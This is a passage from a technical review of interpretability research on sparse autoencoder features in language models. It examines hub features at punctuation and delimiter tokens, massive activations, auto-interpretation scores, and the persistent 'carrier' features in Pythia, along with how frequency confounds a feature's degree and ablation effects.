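Neither result shows that every dense feature is meaningful. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

### Tokens as hubs

Studies of tokens do rank hubs, and punctuation is near the top. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) built a graph for each of six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The nodes are the model's 128,000 to 201,000 vocabulary tokens. An edge joins two tokens if their input embeddings, the vectors that represent them before the first layer, have a cosine similarity above a threshold. Hu chose thresholds that gave a mean degree of 1.4 to 2.6.

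In all six models, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the highest degree contain no letter or digit. They are mostly closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks fused with line breaks. Two pairs of models have almost the same embeddings, so there are fewer than six independent cases, but the result is still very uniform.

The degrees have a heavy tail with an exponent of about 2.2. Hu found a comparable tail after replacing the embeddings with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the largest hubs can reach their size without any special organisation of the vocabulary. The random vectors don't represent tokens, so they can't explain why the hubs are punctuation. One possible reason is that vocabularies contain many near-copies of punctuation tokens, such as a bracket and semicolon followed by one, two or three line breaks. Between 26% and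 42% of all edges join tokens that differ only in capitalisation or surrounding whitespace.

Hu also tested whether the edges matter when the model generates text. He turned every input embedding of Qwen3-8B by about 8 degrees away from its neighbours, which deleted 92% of the edges. Turning the embeddings by the same angle in random directions deleted only 9%. On two prompts, the two edited models produced text with indistinguishable statistics for repetition and several other properties. The model stayed fluent after losing nearly all its edges, so it probably doesn't depend heavily on the hubs they form, although two prompts are a small sample.

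The prediction hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found are more useful to the model. Each passage has a list of neighbours, the ten tokens most likely to come next according to the model, and a hub is again a token on at least 100 lists. The researchers used 50,000 passages of 20 words from each corpus, and every model had at least one token on more than 10,000 lists. When they tested Pythia on a sample of the Pile, a varied collection of text, the top five hubs were the line break, "and", "the", the comma and "in".

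These hubs tend to be tokens that are common in the text being studied. The rank correlation between how often a token appeared on Pythia's lists and how often it occurred in the Pile sample was 0.71, but it fell to 0.25 when the frequencies came from a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Common tokens are easier to guess, so this gap doesn't show that predicting hubs is a clever strategy, though predicting commas often is sensible when commas are common. Hubs were present from the start of training, and their match with token frequency improved later.

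A line break can be a hub in either of these ways even if no SAE feature for line breaks is a hub. The token studies do help explain why a model would have dedicated features for such tokens.

### Why models have features at delimiters

Delimiter features are hubs partly because delimiters occur in every kind of text. Commas appear in both biology textbooks and history books, so a comma feature co-occurs with features from all subjects, while a feature for enzymes co-occurs mostly with other biology features. Training also favors frequent signals, since a feature that improves the reconstruction on 4% of tokens improves the training objective more than one that gives the same improvement per token but fires on only 0.004%.

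Many features depend on a small set of tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. Across models, layers and data sets, these tokens accounted for more than half the activation in 30% to 78% of the features examined. Because the measure covers all tokens, not only punctuation, it supports the idea of token detectors in general.

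The other part of the reason is that models seem to collect information at delimiters. At a full stop, a language model can attend to every word of the sentence, and the full stop has little meaning of its own to preserve. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Microscope* that the vectors for punctuation and determiners carry a surprising amount of context. Deleting stopwords, articles and commas lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on a version of BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts. Scores fell even when they deleted only tokens that seemed irrelevant. However, text without commas is unusual, which could explain some of the loss.

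Interventions inside the model avoid this problem, and they suggest that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation tokens. According to *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), the vectors at punctuation marks in some layers of GPT-2 are necessary and sufficient for the model to answer correctly. The effect is much weaker in DeepSeek and absent in Gemma. Most of the feature graphs with known problems around format tokens come from Gemma or GPT-2, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

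In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for tokens whose similarity in direction to the other tokens in a text predicts the lengths of those other tokens' vectors. They call these tokens magnets, and say a magnet "repels" if vectors that point the same way are short. In the early layers of five models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words, such as "the", and in one worked example also included the full stop. When they set the vectors of the strong repelling magnets in BERT's early layers to zero, its accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell from 91% to below 10%, but it kept most of its performance on tasks about meaning. Zeroing a token vector removes many features at once, so the experiment shows that grammar depends on these positions but not which features are responsible.

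### Massive activations

Format tokens can also have extreme activations. In most transformers, a few entries of the activation vector become hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal on a handful of tokens, typically the first token of the text and sometimes an early delimiter. Researchers call these massive activations. The same tokens are often attention sinks, meaning that many attention heads attend heavily to them regardless of what the tokens mean.

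*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens. One or two early feed-forward blocks detect a particular direction in their input and add huge values to a few entries. Each later block adds its output to what is already there, so the values persist until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62.

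In between, every block normalises the vector before using it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Take a vector with just four entries: 1, 2, 1,000 and −1. After normalisation it is about 0.001 × 2, 0.002 × 2, 2 and −0.001 × 2, so almost nothing remains except the large entry. Change the three small entries, and the result barely changes. Every affected token therefore looks nearly the same to the next block, whatever the text, and attention heads can use this constant as a place to send attention that they don't need elsewhere. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, so neither is essential.

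Which token gets the large values depends on the model and on how researchers prepare the input:

- In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) reports massive activations on the first full stop. If a start-of-text token comes first, they move to that token, and the full stop loses them.
- In LLaMA2, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding a start-of-text token did not change their locations. In Mixtral, some of them moved to it.
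- In Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found them only when the input included the start-of-text token.

One setting in the code that feeds text to the model can therefore add or remove a cluster of format features in an SAE graph. The Gemma-2 result also fits Clarke and colleagues' experience with special tokens in the same model family.

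### Features that rebuild the massive activations

An SAE has to reconstruct these huge values too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on middle layers of ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). A TopK SAE can reconstruct a value along one direction in many ways. Suppose the value is 100. One feature that points along PC1 can supply it with an activation of 100. Two features that point 60 degrees to either side of PC1 can also supply it with activations of 100 each, because each contributes 50 along PC1 and their sideways parts of 87 cancel. TopK limits the number of active features but does not penalize the size of their activations, so within that limit it does not favor the simpler solution.

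Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features "tiles". Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the features that ever fire, and almost none reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. Yet the tiles look very important. In the example, removing one of the two features leaves PC1 short by 50 and a sideways error of 87 uncancelled. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part from the most important features of four models, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

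In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most had no counterpart in a second SAE. Across the five worst-affected models, a random 50 would include only 19 to 27 features without a counterpart. An ablation graph could therefore contain highly connected features that don't reappear in the next training run.

Co-occurrence graphs have a related problem, although Delisle and Tan did not build any. In Llama, the large values sit mainly on the start-of-text token, and the SAE's 62 tiles fire almost only there. Suppose they all fire on the first token of every 1,000-token document and nowhere else. Each pair then has a Jaccard similarity of 1, a phi coefficient of 1 and a lift of 1,000, so each tile has 61 strong edges under any of these measures. The tiles fire on only 0.1% of tokens, so their high degree does not come from high frequency, and correcting for frequency won't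 remove it.

Leaving out the first token would help in Llama-3.1-8B, where it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%. A more general remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raises the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing the strength of activations also works, because in the example the penalty is 200 for the two-feature solution and 100 for the single feature.

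The Gemma 2 models are less affected, with most of their top 50 features recurring under TopK. This is reassuring about the classes of dense features that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Delisle and Tan's SAE for that model had two features closely aligned with PC1, and both recurred in every run. Sun and colleagues also found a pair of dense features that reconstruct PC1.

### Three kinds of punctuation feature

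A label such as "fires on commas" can fit features with very different roles. A comma detector fires on every comma. A clause-boundary feature fires where a clause ends, whether a comma, a full stop or something else marks the end. A topic feature can fire on commas if the model stores the sentence's topic there. The table shows how invented examples of each feature would respond to four punctuation marks.

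| Punctuation mark | Comma detector | Clause-boundary feature | Banking-topic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comma in "leeks, carrots and salt" | ● | | |
| The comma in "When the bank failed, savers panicked." | ● | ● | ● |
| The full stop in the same sentence | | ● | ● |
| The comma in "When the whistle blew, fans cheered." | ● | ● | |

There is good evidence for features that detect particular tokens, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler's sentence-boundary features seem to fit the second column. The evidence for the third column comes from whole token vectors, such as those at GPT-2's full stops, rather than from an identified SAE feature. Context-binding features carry a topic, but they fire over long stretches of text, not just at delimiters.

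A measure of token concentration can't distinguish these features. If the banking feature fires only on commas and full stops, all its activation comes from two tokens, and all the comma detector's comes from one. An automatic label based on the strongest passages could also miss the difference, particularly if the prompt highlights only the comma. Editing the text is more informative. Changing the sentence's topic but keeping the comma should stop the banking feature from firing, while replacing the comma with a dash and keeping the rest of the sentence should stop the comma detector. Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test when they added line breaks.

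The edge rule determines which of these features becomes a hub. A count threshold makes the comma detector the more likely hub, because it fires far more often than the banking feature. A high enough lift threshold removes all of the comma detector's edges, but the banking feature can still link to other features about banks.

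## Whether high-degree features are interpretable and matter to the model

Three questions about a hub need separate answers: whether it has a clear label, whether its edges make sense, and whether removing it changes the model. A comma detector with a thousand edges, for example, would be easy to label, but its edges might lead to features for recipes, lawsuits and enzymes that share nothing except commas, and the model might predict text almost as well without it. A study of two small language models provides evidence on all three questions. In the smaller model, the hubs with the worst labels seem to matter most.

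### How a label gets a score

In auto-interpretation, a language model reads passages in which a feature fires and writes a label for it. A test then measures how well the label predicts the feature's activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common version. The researchers take 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescale the feature's activation on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 reads five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and suggests what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses only this explanation to predict the activation of every token in a set of test fragments. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

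Other tests ask for less. In detection, the model only has to decide whether a passage contains a firing, and in fuzzing, whether a highlighted token is one. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) scores both tests with

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the firings that the model identifies, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the firings it misses. On ordinary text, this score flatters frequent features. If a feature fires on 5% of tokens, and its firings are independent, about 81% of 32-token passages contain at least one. A model that answers "yes" every time would score 0.89 without reading the label. *Binary Sparse Coding* also gives a version adjusted for frequency, since its features range over many orders of magnitude and the most frequent one fires on more than half of all tokens.

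Intruder detection does not require a label for the feature. A judge sees several passages that activate the feature and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses four activating examples and one intruder, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and counts a feature as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time.

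### What a high score can hide

The label "commas" would score nearly perfectly for a comma detector on most of these tests. It describes when the feature fires, but not what the feature contributes to the model's predictions or why it has so many edges. Any feature that responds to a single token can easily score well this way.

The same label, "commas", can also score well when it is wrong, for example if the feature fires on commas only in text about banks. If the test uses more of the fragments where the feature fires most strongly, they are all about banks, and "commas" predicts the feature perfectly. If half of the test fragments are random text about other subjects, and every fragment has three commas, half of the predicted firings are wrong, but the correlation is still about 0.70. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a mixture of strongly activating and random fragments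 by default. Test text is one of many choices that affect the score, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices of this kind dominate the variance in auto-interpretation scores.

Some well-scored labels are also too broad because their features often don't fire on text similar to their activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new text resembling each feature's activating examples, then measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it fired on that text. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06), so low sensitivity is not specific to hubs.

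Features can get good automated interpretability scores even when the model is untrained. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that these scores do not separate trained transformers from random ones. A transformer with random weights still maps a comma and a full stop to different vectors, and an SAE can learn a feature for that difference.

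Frequent features often have the opposite problem, which is that no short label fits them. In the study of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, researchers compared the most and least stable features at matched firing frequencies and found no difference in interpretability. This was because the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature had a clear meaning. A comparison of language-model hubs with equally frequent ordinary features could show no difference for the same reason.

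### The carrier scaffold

Stecher and colleagues looked for features that form early in a model's training and last until the end. They trained TopK SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, at seven checkpoints between step 0, when its weights are random, and step 143,000, when training stops. They did the same for Pythia-410M. They matched each feature to the one at the next checkpoint whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlated best with its own, provided the correlation was at least 0.5.

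A feature counts as a persistent carrier if its chain of matches is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 carriers and Pythia-410M has 49. In Pythia-160M, 73% of the carriers already existed at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Stecher and colleagues call the carriers and the links between them the "carrier scaffold", and argue that the rest of the model's features are organised around it.

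Edges in this graph represent containment. An edge runs from feature $u$ to feature $v$ in a later layer if $u$ fires on a large enough share of $v$'s tokens, the pair's lift exceeds 2, $u$ fires more often than $v$, and the edge appears in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the tokens. Hubs are therefore broad by construction. Stecher and colleagues call a feature a root if it contains at least ten others and a leaf if it contains none. The number of features that each feature contains has a heavy-tailed distribution.

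The graph of the fully trained Pythia-160M has 254 roots among 2,408 active features, but the graph at step 0 already had 190 among 3,327. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still receives real text, in which some tokens are common and some tend to occur near each other. Containing ten features is evidently not enough to show that a feature has a learned role. The share of active features that can be reached from the carriers by following arrows changes more during training, growing from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end.

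### Details that do not fit together

The main text gives the SAE an expansion factor of 64, or 49,152 features per layer, but the caption of the label table gives a factor of 4, or 3,072 features. The larger figure must be right, because the paper discusses features numbered as high as 48,496.

That dictionary is very large for the amount of training. With 4,000 steps and 64 activation vectors per step, each SAE saw about 256,000 vectors, or roughly five per feature, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. An appendix gives the usual number as 128,000. However, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer SAE training and with other random starts. The number of carriers changed by at most 12% across random starts, and in Pythia-410M, removing the carriers always hurt the model more than removing other broad features.

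A feature also had to fire on at least 0.5% of the 20,000 tokens to count as active. With 32 features firing per token, the average feature in such a dictionary fires on 0.065% of tokens, so the cut-off is almost eight times the average. The cut-off excludes about 99% of the features in the four dictionaries, so even the leaves are frequent features for this SAE, and most of the narrow features that a broad one might contain are missing.

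The paper uses the term "containment index" in two ways. The formula defines it for a pair of features, as a share between 0 and 1, but the results report values as high as 243 for single features. In the results, it appears to be a count of contained features.

The formula for lift also looks wrong. It divides the share of $v$'s tokens on which $u$ fires by both features' frequencies instead of only by $u$'s, so if $v$ fires on 1% of tokens, the result is 100 times too high. An always-active feature should fail the test, but under the printed formula it would score 100 when paired with this $v$ and pass easily. This may be a misprint that never affected the code. If the code used the same formula, the rule against chance overlap had almost no effect.

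Finally, the paper reports 916 edges in the scaffold of Pythia-160M. A graph of only the 51 carriers can have at most 734 edges from an earlier layer to a later one. A graph that also includes the 1,484 features reachable from them would have at least 1,484 edges, one for each reachable feature. The 916 edges must therefore come from a graph with somewhat different rules.

### The carriers' labels

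Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the 51 carriers of Pythia-160M from each feature's eight strongest tokens and the kind of next token the feature promotes. The model's confidence was high for 20 labels, medium for 12 and low for 19. They report that 82% of labelable carriers received a high- or medium-confidence label, but they exclude 12 carriers as unlabelable. The share of all 51 carriers is 63%.

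A second language model then labelled 20 randomly chosen carriers without access to the first labels, and it named the same concept for 18 of them. This is good evidence that the labels are not peculiar to one model. However, both models labelled each feature from the same eight tokens, and nobody tested whether the labels predict where the features fire. A feature that fires on 5% of the sample is active on 1,000 tokens, and eight of those are a small and extreme selection.

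The two models' confidence levels matched in only ten of the 20 cases. When they differed, the second model's confidence was more often higher, mostly on features for broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. For feature 13486 in layer 2, all eight tokens are the symbol that software shows when it cannot decode a character. The first model labelled this feature as noise, with low confidence, and the second labelled it as an encoding-error feature, with high confidence. The poorly labelled group therefore includes features with clear triggers. The first model's confidence seems to depend partly on how meaningful a trigger looks to a reader of English.

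### Whether the edges make sense

The paper traces one hub in detail, feature 4795 in layer 8. It fires on words that open a sentence and set up its logic, such as "Although", "Despite", "If" and "However". Its containment index of 243 is the highest of any carrier with a high-confidence label. One would expect it to contain features for particular kinds of opening, such as concessions or conditions.

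Stecher and colleagues found that only three of the seven broad features listed below it are real specialisations of this kind. The other four fall within its tokens for what they call distributional reasons. One of these four is for fragments next to slashes, and another is for hashtags and function words. Further down are features for nouns such as "Partner" and "leader" and for past-tense verbs such as "played" and "crowned". The trace also includes four direct descendants in layer 2 and four in layer 5, although under the stated rule, arrows only go from earlier layers to later ones.

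The paper calls 99.6% of the scaffold's edges "predictive" instead of taxonomic, meaning the two features share fewer than half of their eight strongest tokens. Two unrelated features would also pass this test, as did 95.2% of the edges outside the scaffold. The decoder directions are better evidence that linked carriers have something in common. In Pythia-410M, the typical cosine between two linked carriers is about 0.43, 12 times the value for random carriers from the same two layers and about four times the value for pairs that fail the containment test. Some linked carriers may be the same feature in two layers, like the panic feature that Balcells and colleagues followed through GPT-2.

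Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, systematically examined such edges in SAEs trained on image data. They draw an arrow from a parent to a child if the parent is active on at least 90% of the child's images, giving more weight to images that activate the child strongly. They then delete every feature whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary (308 or more children). They write that such features are often "noisy, always active nodes without real semantic meaning". When they skipped this step for an ordinary TopK SAE, the graph grew, but its features responded to less coherent sets of images on average.

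The deletion means their results describe small and medium-sized hubs. In the TopK SAE for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, 225 parents have an average of 13 children each. These families did well on two tests of meaning. Parents usually responded to more varied images than their children, and the children of one parent tended to respond to similar images.

The variety test could not have detected the deleted features. Grandien and colleagues measure a feature's coherence by the average similarity between the images that activate it, and count a parent as more abstract if it is less coherent than its child. A feature equally active on every image has the coherence of a random collection of images, so it would pass as the parent of any meaningful feature. The sibling-similarity test is more likely to detect such a feature, because the feature's children would be no more alike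 than features chosen at random.

Edges within feature families can be reliable for different reasons. One SAE has a bird feature whose descendants include features for roosters, hens and eggs, but also angels, probably because they have wings. Another parent, for "pool", covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look different but share a word in their captions. In a third family, the parent fires mostly on birds against an open sky, and its children include features for the moon and for plants. Grandien and colleagues attribute this failure to spurious co-occurrence.

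They also tested an SAE with a hierarchy built into its design, with 361 parent features and 16 children each. The children fired consistently with their parents, but the parents were usually more specific than the children, and many children had no recognisable meaning. An edge between features that reliably fire together may therefore not be meaningful, even when training forces them to fire together.

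### What removing the carriers costs

Stecher and colleagues removed all the carriers from all four layers at once and measured the increase in the model's prediction error in nats. An increase of 0.90 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. They repeated this with two comparison groups of about the same size. One was other broad features, roots in the same layers that did not persist long enough to be carriers. The other was leaves that fire about as often as the carriers.

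| Features removed | Pythia-160M: extra loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M: extra loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Other broad features | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Frequency-matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In both models, the carriers matter more to the model than leaves that fire equally often, so frequency alone does not explain their effect. This is the strongest result in the study. Matching for frequency is important because frequent features are more likely to persist. Of the features that fired most broadly at step 1,000, 43% survived to the end of Pythia-160M's training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest.

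The carriers are not typical hubs, though, because Stecher and colleagues selected them for lasting. The other broad features are closer to hubs in general, but their results differ between the two models. Removing them raises the loss by 0.58 nats more than removing the leaves in Pythia-160M, but by 0.10 nats less in Pythia-410M. If containing many features made a feature important, removing the broad features should have raised the loss more in both models. Neither comparison fully controls for frequency, because the leaves match the carriers' frequencies but may not match those of the other broad features.

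In the smaller model, the effects of carriers and leaves differ by 0.91 nats, which is a meaningful difference. The paper describes this gap as a factor of about 91, but a ratio is the wrong summary because the leaves' effect is slightly negative and its interval includes zero. A tiny change in that effect could make the ratio a thousand or minus a thousand. In Pythia-410M, the difference is 0.28 nats and the ratio is only 2.2.

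Stecher and colleagues also measure the extra loss against a questionable baseline, a model that already runs on SAE reconstructions. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the reconstruction is so poor that the model predicts better when a constant average replaces the layer's activations. If the baseline includes this layer, the smaller model was already badly degraded before the researchers removed any carriers. The paper is also inconsistent about how they removed features, describing it as setting them to zero in the methods section and as replacing them with their average in the results section. Zeroing a feature changes only the tokens on which it fires, but using the average also adds a little of the feature to every other token, and adds more for frequent features.

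### The poorly labelled carriers

Stecher and colleagues found that removing the 19 carriers with low-confidence labels from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the 32 with high- or medium-confidence labels raised it by only 0.001. Nearly all of the effect seems to come from features for broken characters, fragments of foreign scripts and similar text, and almost none from features for connectives and word endings.

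The interval for the poorly labelled group runs from 0.06 to 2.55 nats, so its effect could be almost nothing or more than twice the effect of all the carriers together. The estimate comes from 32 chunks of text, and the wide interval suggests that a few of them dominate, perhaps because they contain many broken characters. The interval for the well-labelled carriers runs from −0.31 to 0.17, so they may have a modest effect too. The study does not compare how often the two groups fire, and a difference in firing rate could explain part of the difference in effect. Layer alone probably does not explain it, since layer 2 has 11 poorly labelled carriers and 18 well-labelled ones.

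Stecher and colleagues argue that the split answers the objection that the scaffold is only an effect of how the model divides text into tokens. They say the result holds even without the debris features, but the measurements are evidence against this. With those features excluded, removing the remaining carriers raises the loss by 0.001 nats, while removing the frequency-matched leaves lowers it by 0.01.

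Massive activations are another possible explanation, but neither this study nor Delisle and Tan tested it. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, 93% of the variance lies along a single direction. Some of the poorly labelled carriers could be features that jointly reconstruct this direction, so that removing any one of them harms the model. Stecher and colleagues report signs of massive activations in the same model. The largest single entry they found in layer 5 is about 16 times the average length of an entire activation vector.

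Tiles could pass the test for persistence, because Stecher and colleagues match features by when they fire rather than by direction. If two SAEs reconstruct the large values on the same tokens from different directions, their tiles would still match. Features that fire only on the first token of each text would also clear the 0.5% cut-off if the texts were no longer than 200 tokens. There is some evidence that the carriers are not tiles, since their directions move steadily towards their final values during training, whereas arbitrary tiles should keep changing. But that result covers all the carriers, and the 19 that matter might differ. Measuring how closely those 19 align with the dominant direction would be a quick check.

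Delisle and Tan found that features with large ablation effects tend to have poor labels when massive activations dominate. They took the 100 most important features of a Pythia-1.4B SAE, had one language model label them, and had another predict from the labels where the features fire. The accuracy score was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. When they retrained the SAE without the dominant direction, the score for its most important features was 0.73. With the two language models' roles swapped, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. However, scores fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

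The same features were also little use for controlling the model. Delisle and Tan picked five of the 50 most important features and changed their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. This never worked in Pythia-1.4B, but it worked 32% of the time when the ranking left out features that align with the dominant direction. A large loss after ablation can therefore show that the reconstruction depends on a feature, even if the feature does nothing specific that a researcher could use.

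### Effect per firing and total effect

Stecher and colleagues also removed carriers one at a time, measured the effect per firing, and found no significant difference between carriers with many, some or few descendants. They conclude that the scaffold's importance appears only when many features are removed together. But the two experiments also average the loss differently, since the group removal uses all tokens and the single removals use only tokens where the feature fires.

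If feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and its removal costs $e_i$ nats per firing, the total effect per token of text is roughly

$$\Delta L_i\approx p_i\,e_i.$$

Suppose removing the line-break feature, which fires on 5% of tokens, raises the model's loss by 0.02 nats per firing, and removing the volcano feature, which fires on 0.05%, raises it by 0.10. The volcano feature matters five times as much per firing, but over a million tokens, removing it adds only 50 nats, compared with 1,000 for the line-break feature. These totals are rough because a change at one token can also affect predictions at later ones.

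In Pythia-410M, the median root fires on 4.8% of tokens and the median leaf on 0.9%. If their effects per firing are the same, the typical root has about five times the total effect because it fires more often. A hub can therefore be important to the model overall even if its effect each time it fires is ordinary. It is uncertain whether the effects per firing are the same, because dividing about 50 carriers into three groups leaves about 17 in each, and a test on groups of that size detects only large differences.

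Effect per firing also depends on frequency, because frequent features tend to fire more strongly. Noël measured how far removing a feature moves the activation vector in Gemma-2-2B. The median was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. If removing the volcano and line-break features moved the vector by 3.60 and 14.76, the volcano feature would have 20 times the effect of the line-break feature per unit of change, compared with five times per firing.

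Dividing a feature's effect by the size of the change can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with equally rare features from a partly random dictionary. The trained features had about 0.68 times the raw effect of the others but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change, and both differences were statistically significant. Noël recommends reporting the normalised effect, which measures how sensitive the model is to a push in the feature's direction. The raw effect is still needed to determine what the model would lose without the feature.

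The choice of token matters even more. Researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that each feature began with the same direction in all six. Between any two of them, the strongest token was the same for only 14% of features. In the controlled comparison, the choice among a feature's tokens accounted for 67% of the variance in measured effects, more than the choice of feature and SAE combined. When a hub fires in thousands of different contexts, its effect at one token is a poor guide to its effect at the others.

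### High out-degree features in causal concept graphs

In ablation graphs, a high out-degree means that removing the feature changes many others. The top hub in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), labelled "Golgi Organization", affects 8,028 later features, though that count does not include the model's output. If a graph is instead fitted to activations, researchers have to test separately whether its hubs have large effects.

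In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) compare the effects of hubs and random features. They average GPT-2 Medium's layer-12 activations over each prompt and train an SAE with 256 features, of which 13 fire per prompt. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they keep the 64 most frequent features and fit a linear structural model with 226 to 260 arrows. On average, the 20 features with the highest out-degree have 5.65 times the effect of 20 random ones.

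This effect is not an effect on GPT-2 Medium. The researchers remove each feature from the fitted linear model and calculate how much the model's predictions for the downstream features change. In a linear model, the answer follows directly from the weights:

$$\Delta_i=\Big(\text{mean of } \lvert W_{ij}\rvert \text{ over downstream } j\Big)\times\sum_x c_i(x),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$, and $c_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on prompt $x$. The language model never runs with the feature removed. The result shows that features with many arrows tend to be strong in the same fitted graph that supplied the arrows.

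The sum over prompts also depends on how often a feature fires. If strengths and weights are equal, a feature that fires on half of the prompts has ten times the effect of one that fires on 5%. Both groups come from the 64 most frequent features, but Meherab and colleagues don't describe any matching within those 64. Their other baselines suggest that activity matters. Features chosen for strong activation score 2.48, and features chosen for high variance score 3.38. The hubs score higher than both, so out-degree adds something beyond activity, at least inside the fitted graph.

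Part of what it adds comes from the definition. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of exactly zero. Meherab and colleagues replace very small denominators with 0.001 and cap each ratio at 10, so such a feature usually contributes a 10 to the average. If 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the rest had the same effect as the hubs, the average would still be 5.65. They acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap for this reason, and suggest drawing random features only from those with outgoing arrows.

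The baseline for random features, 1.03 on all three sets of questions, is also hard to reconcile with the explanation for the cap. Meherab and colleagues take it as a sign that the score is well calibrated. But if a fifth of the features had no outgoing arrows, comparing one random group with another would give an average above 2, because a zero in the denominator raises the average far more than a zero in the numerator lowers it. Either few features lack arrows, which contradicts the explanation for the cap, or the researchers calculated the baseline in some other way. Removing the 20 hubs from GPT-2 Medium itself and measuring the change in its answers would test more directly whether they matter to the model, and would take little computing power for a model of this size.

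## Separating a feature's role from its frequency

Suppose a comma feature and a negation feature each fire on 4% of tokens and each have 500 edges, the typical number for that frequency. The comma feature fires often because writers use a lot of commas. The negation feature fires often because people deny things in every subject, which also gives it many neighbours. If a researcher subtracts the edges that frequency predicts, neither feature has any left. That seems right for the comma feature, but it also removes the edges that made the negation feature a hub, which it had because it is used in every subject.

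### Confounder or mediator

A confounder is a common cause that makes two quantities rise together even if neither affects the other. Frequency can be a confounder because a feature that fires often collects more edges, and removing it also does more damage in total. Hubs would then look important even if their edges had nothing to do with it. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If a concept's generality makes its feature fire often, and the firing brings edges, frequency is how the role raises the degree. Both can be true of the same feature:

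```
text structure ──► frequency ──► degree
                       ▲            ▲
                       │            │
                       └─── role ───┘
```

Comparing features of equal frequency removes every effect on degree that runs through frequency. This includes the contribution of text structure, but also the part of the role's contribution that comes from firing often. Only the role's direct effect on degree remains. The comparison can therefore show whether a role brings more edges than frequency alone would, which is a narrower question than whether the role brings edges.

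Matching features by frequency can also introduce bias. In the diagram, both text structure and role make a feature fire often, so among features of equal frequency, those with more general roles must get less of their frequency from common text. Suppose common text also adds edges directly, as the start-of-text token does when it activates many features at once. Features with general roles would then have fewer edges than format features of the same frequency, even if their roles did nothing to reduce the number.

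A researcher can't tell from a feature's frequency and degree how much of the frequency comes from its role, because the numbers would be the same however much did. Statistical controls still help identify edges that chance alone can explain. After that, the researcher has to change the text, the SAE or the model and see what happens to the hub.

### Five statistical controls

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
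|---|---|---|
| Frequency-matched comparison | Frequency, approximately | How a feature's firings are spread over documents |
| Residual of degree on log frequency | The average relation between frequency and degree | Limits on degree, and features with no edges |
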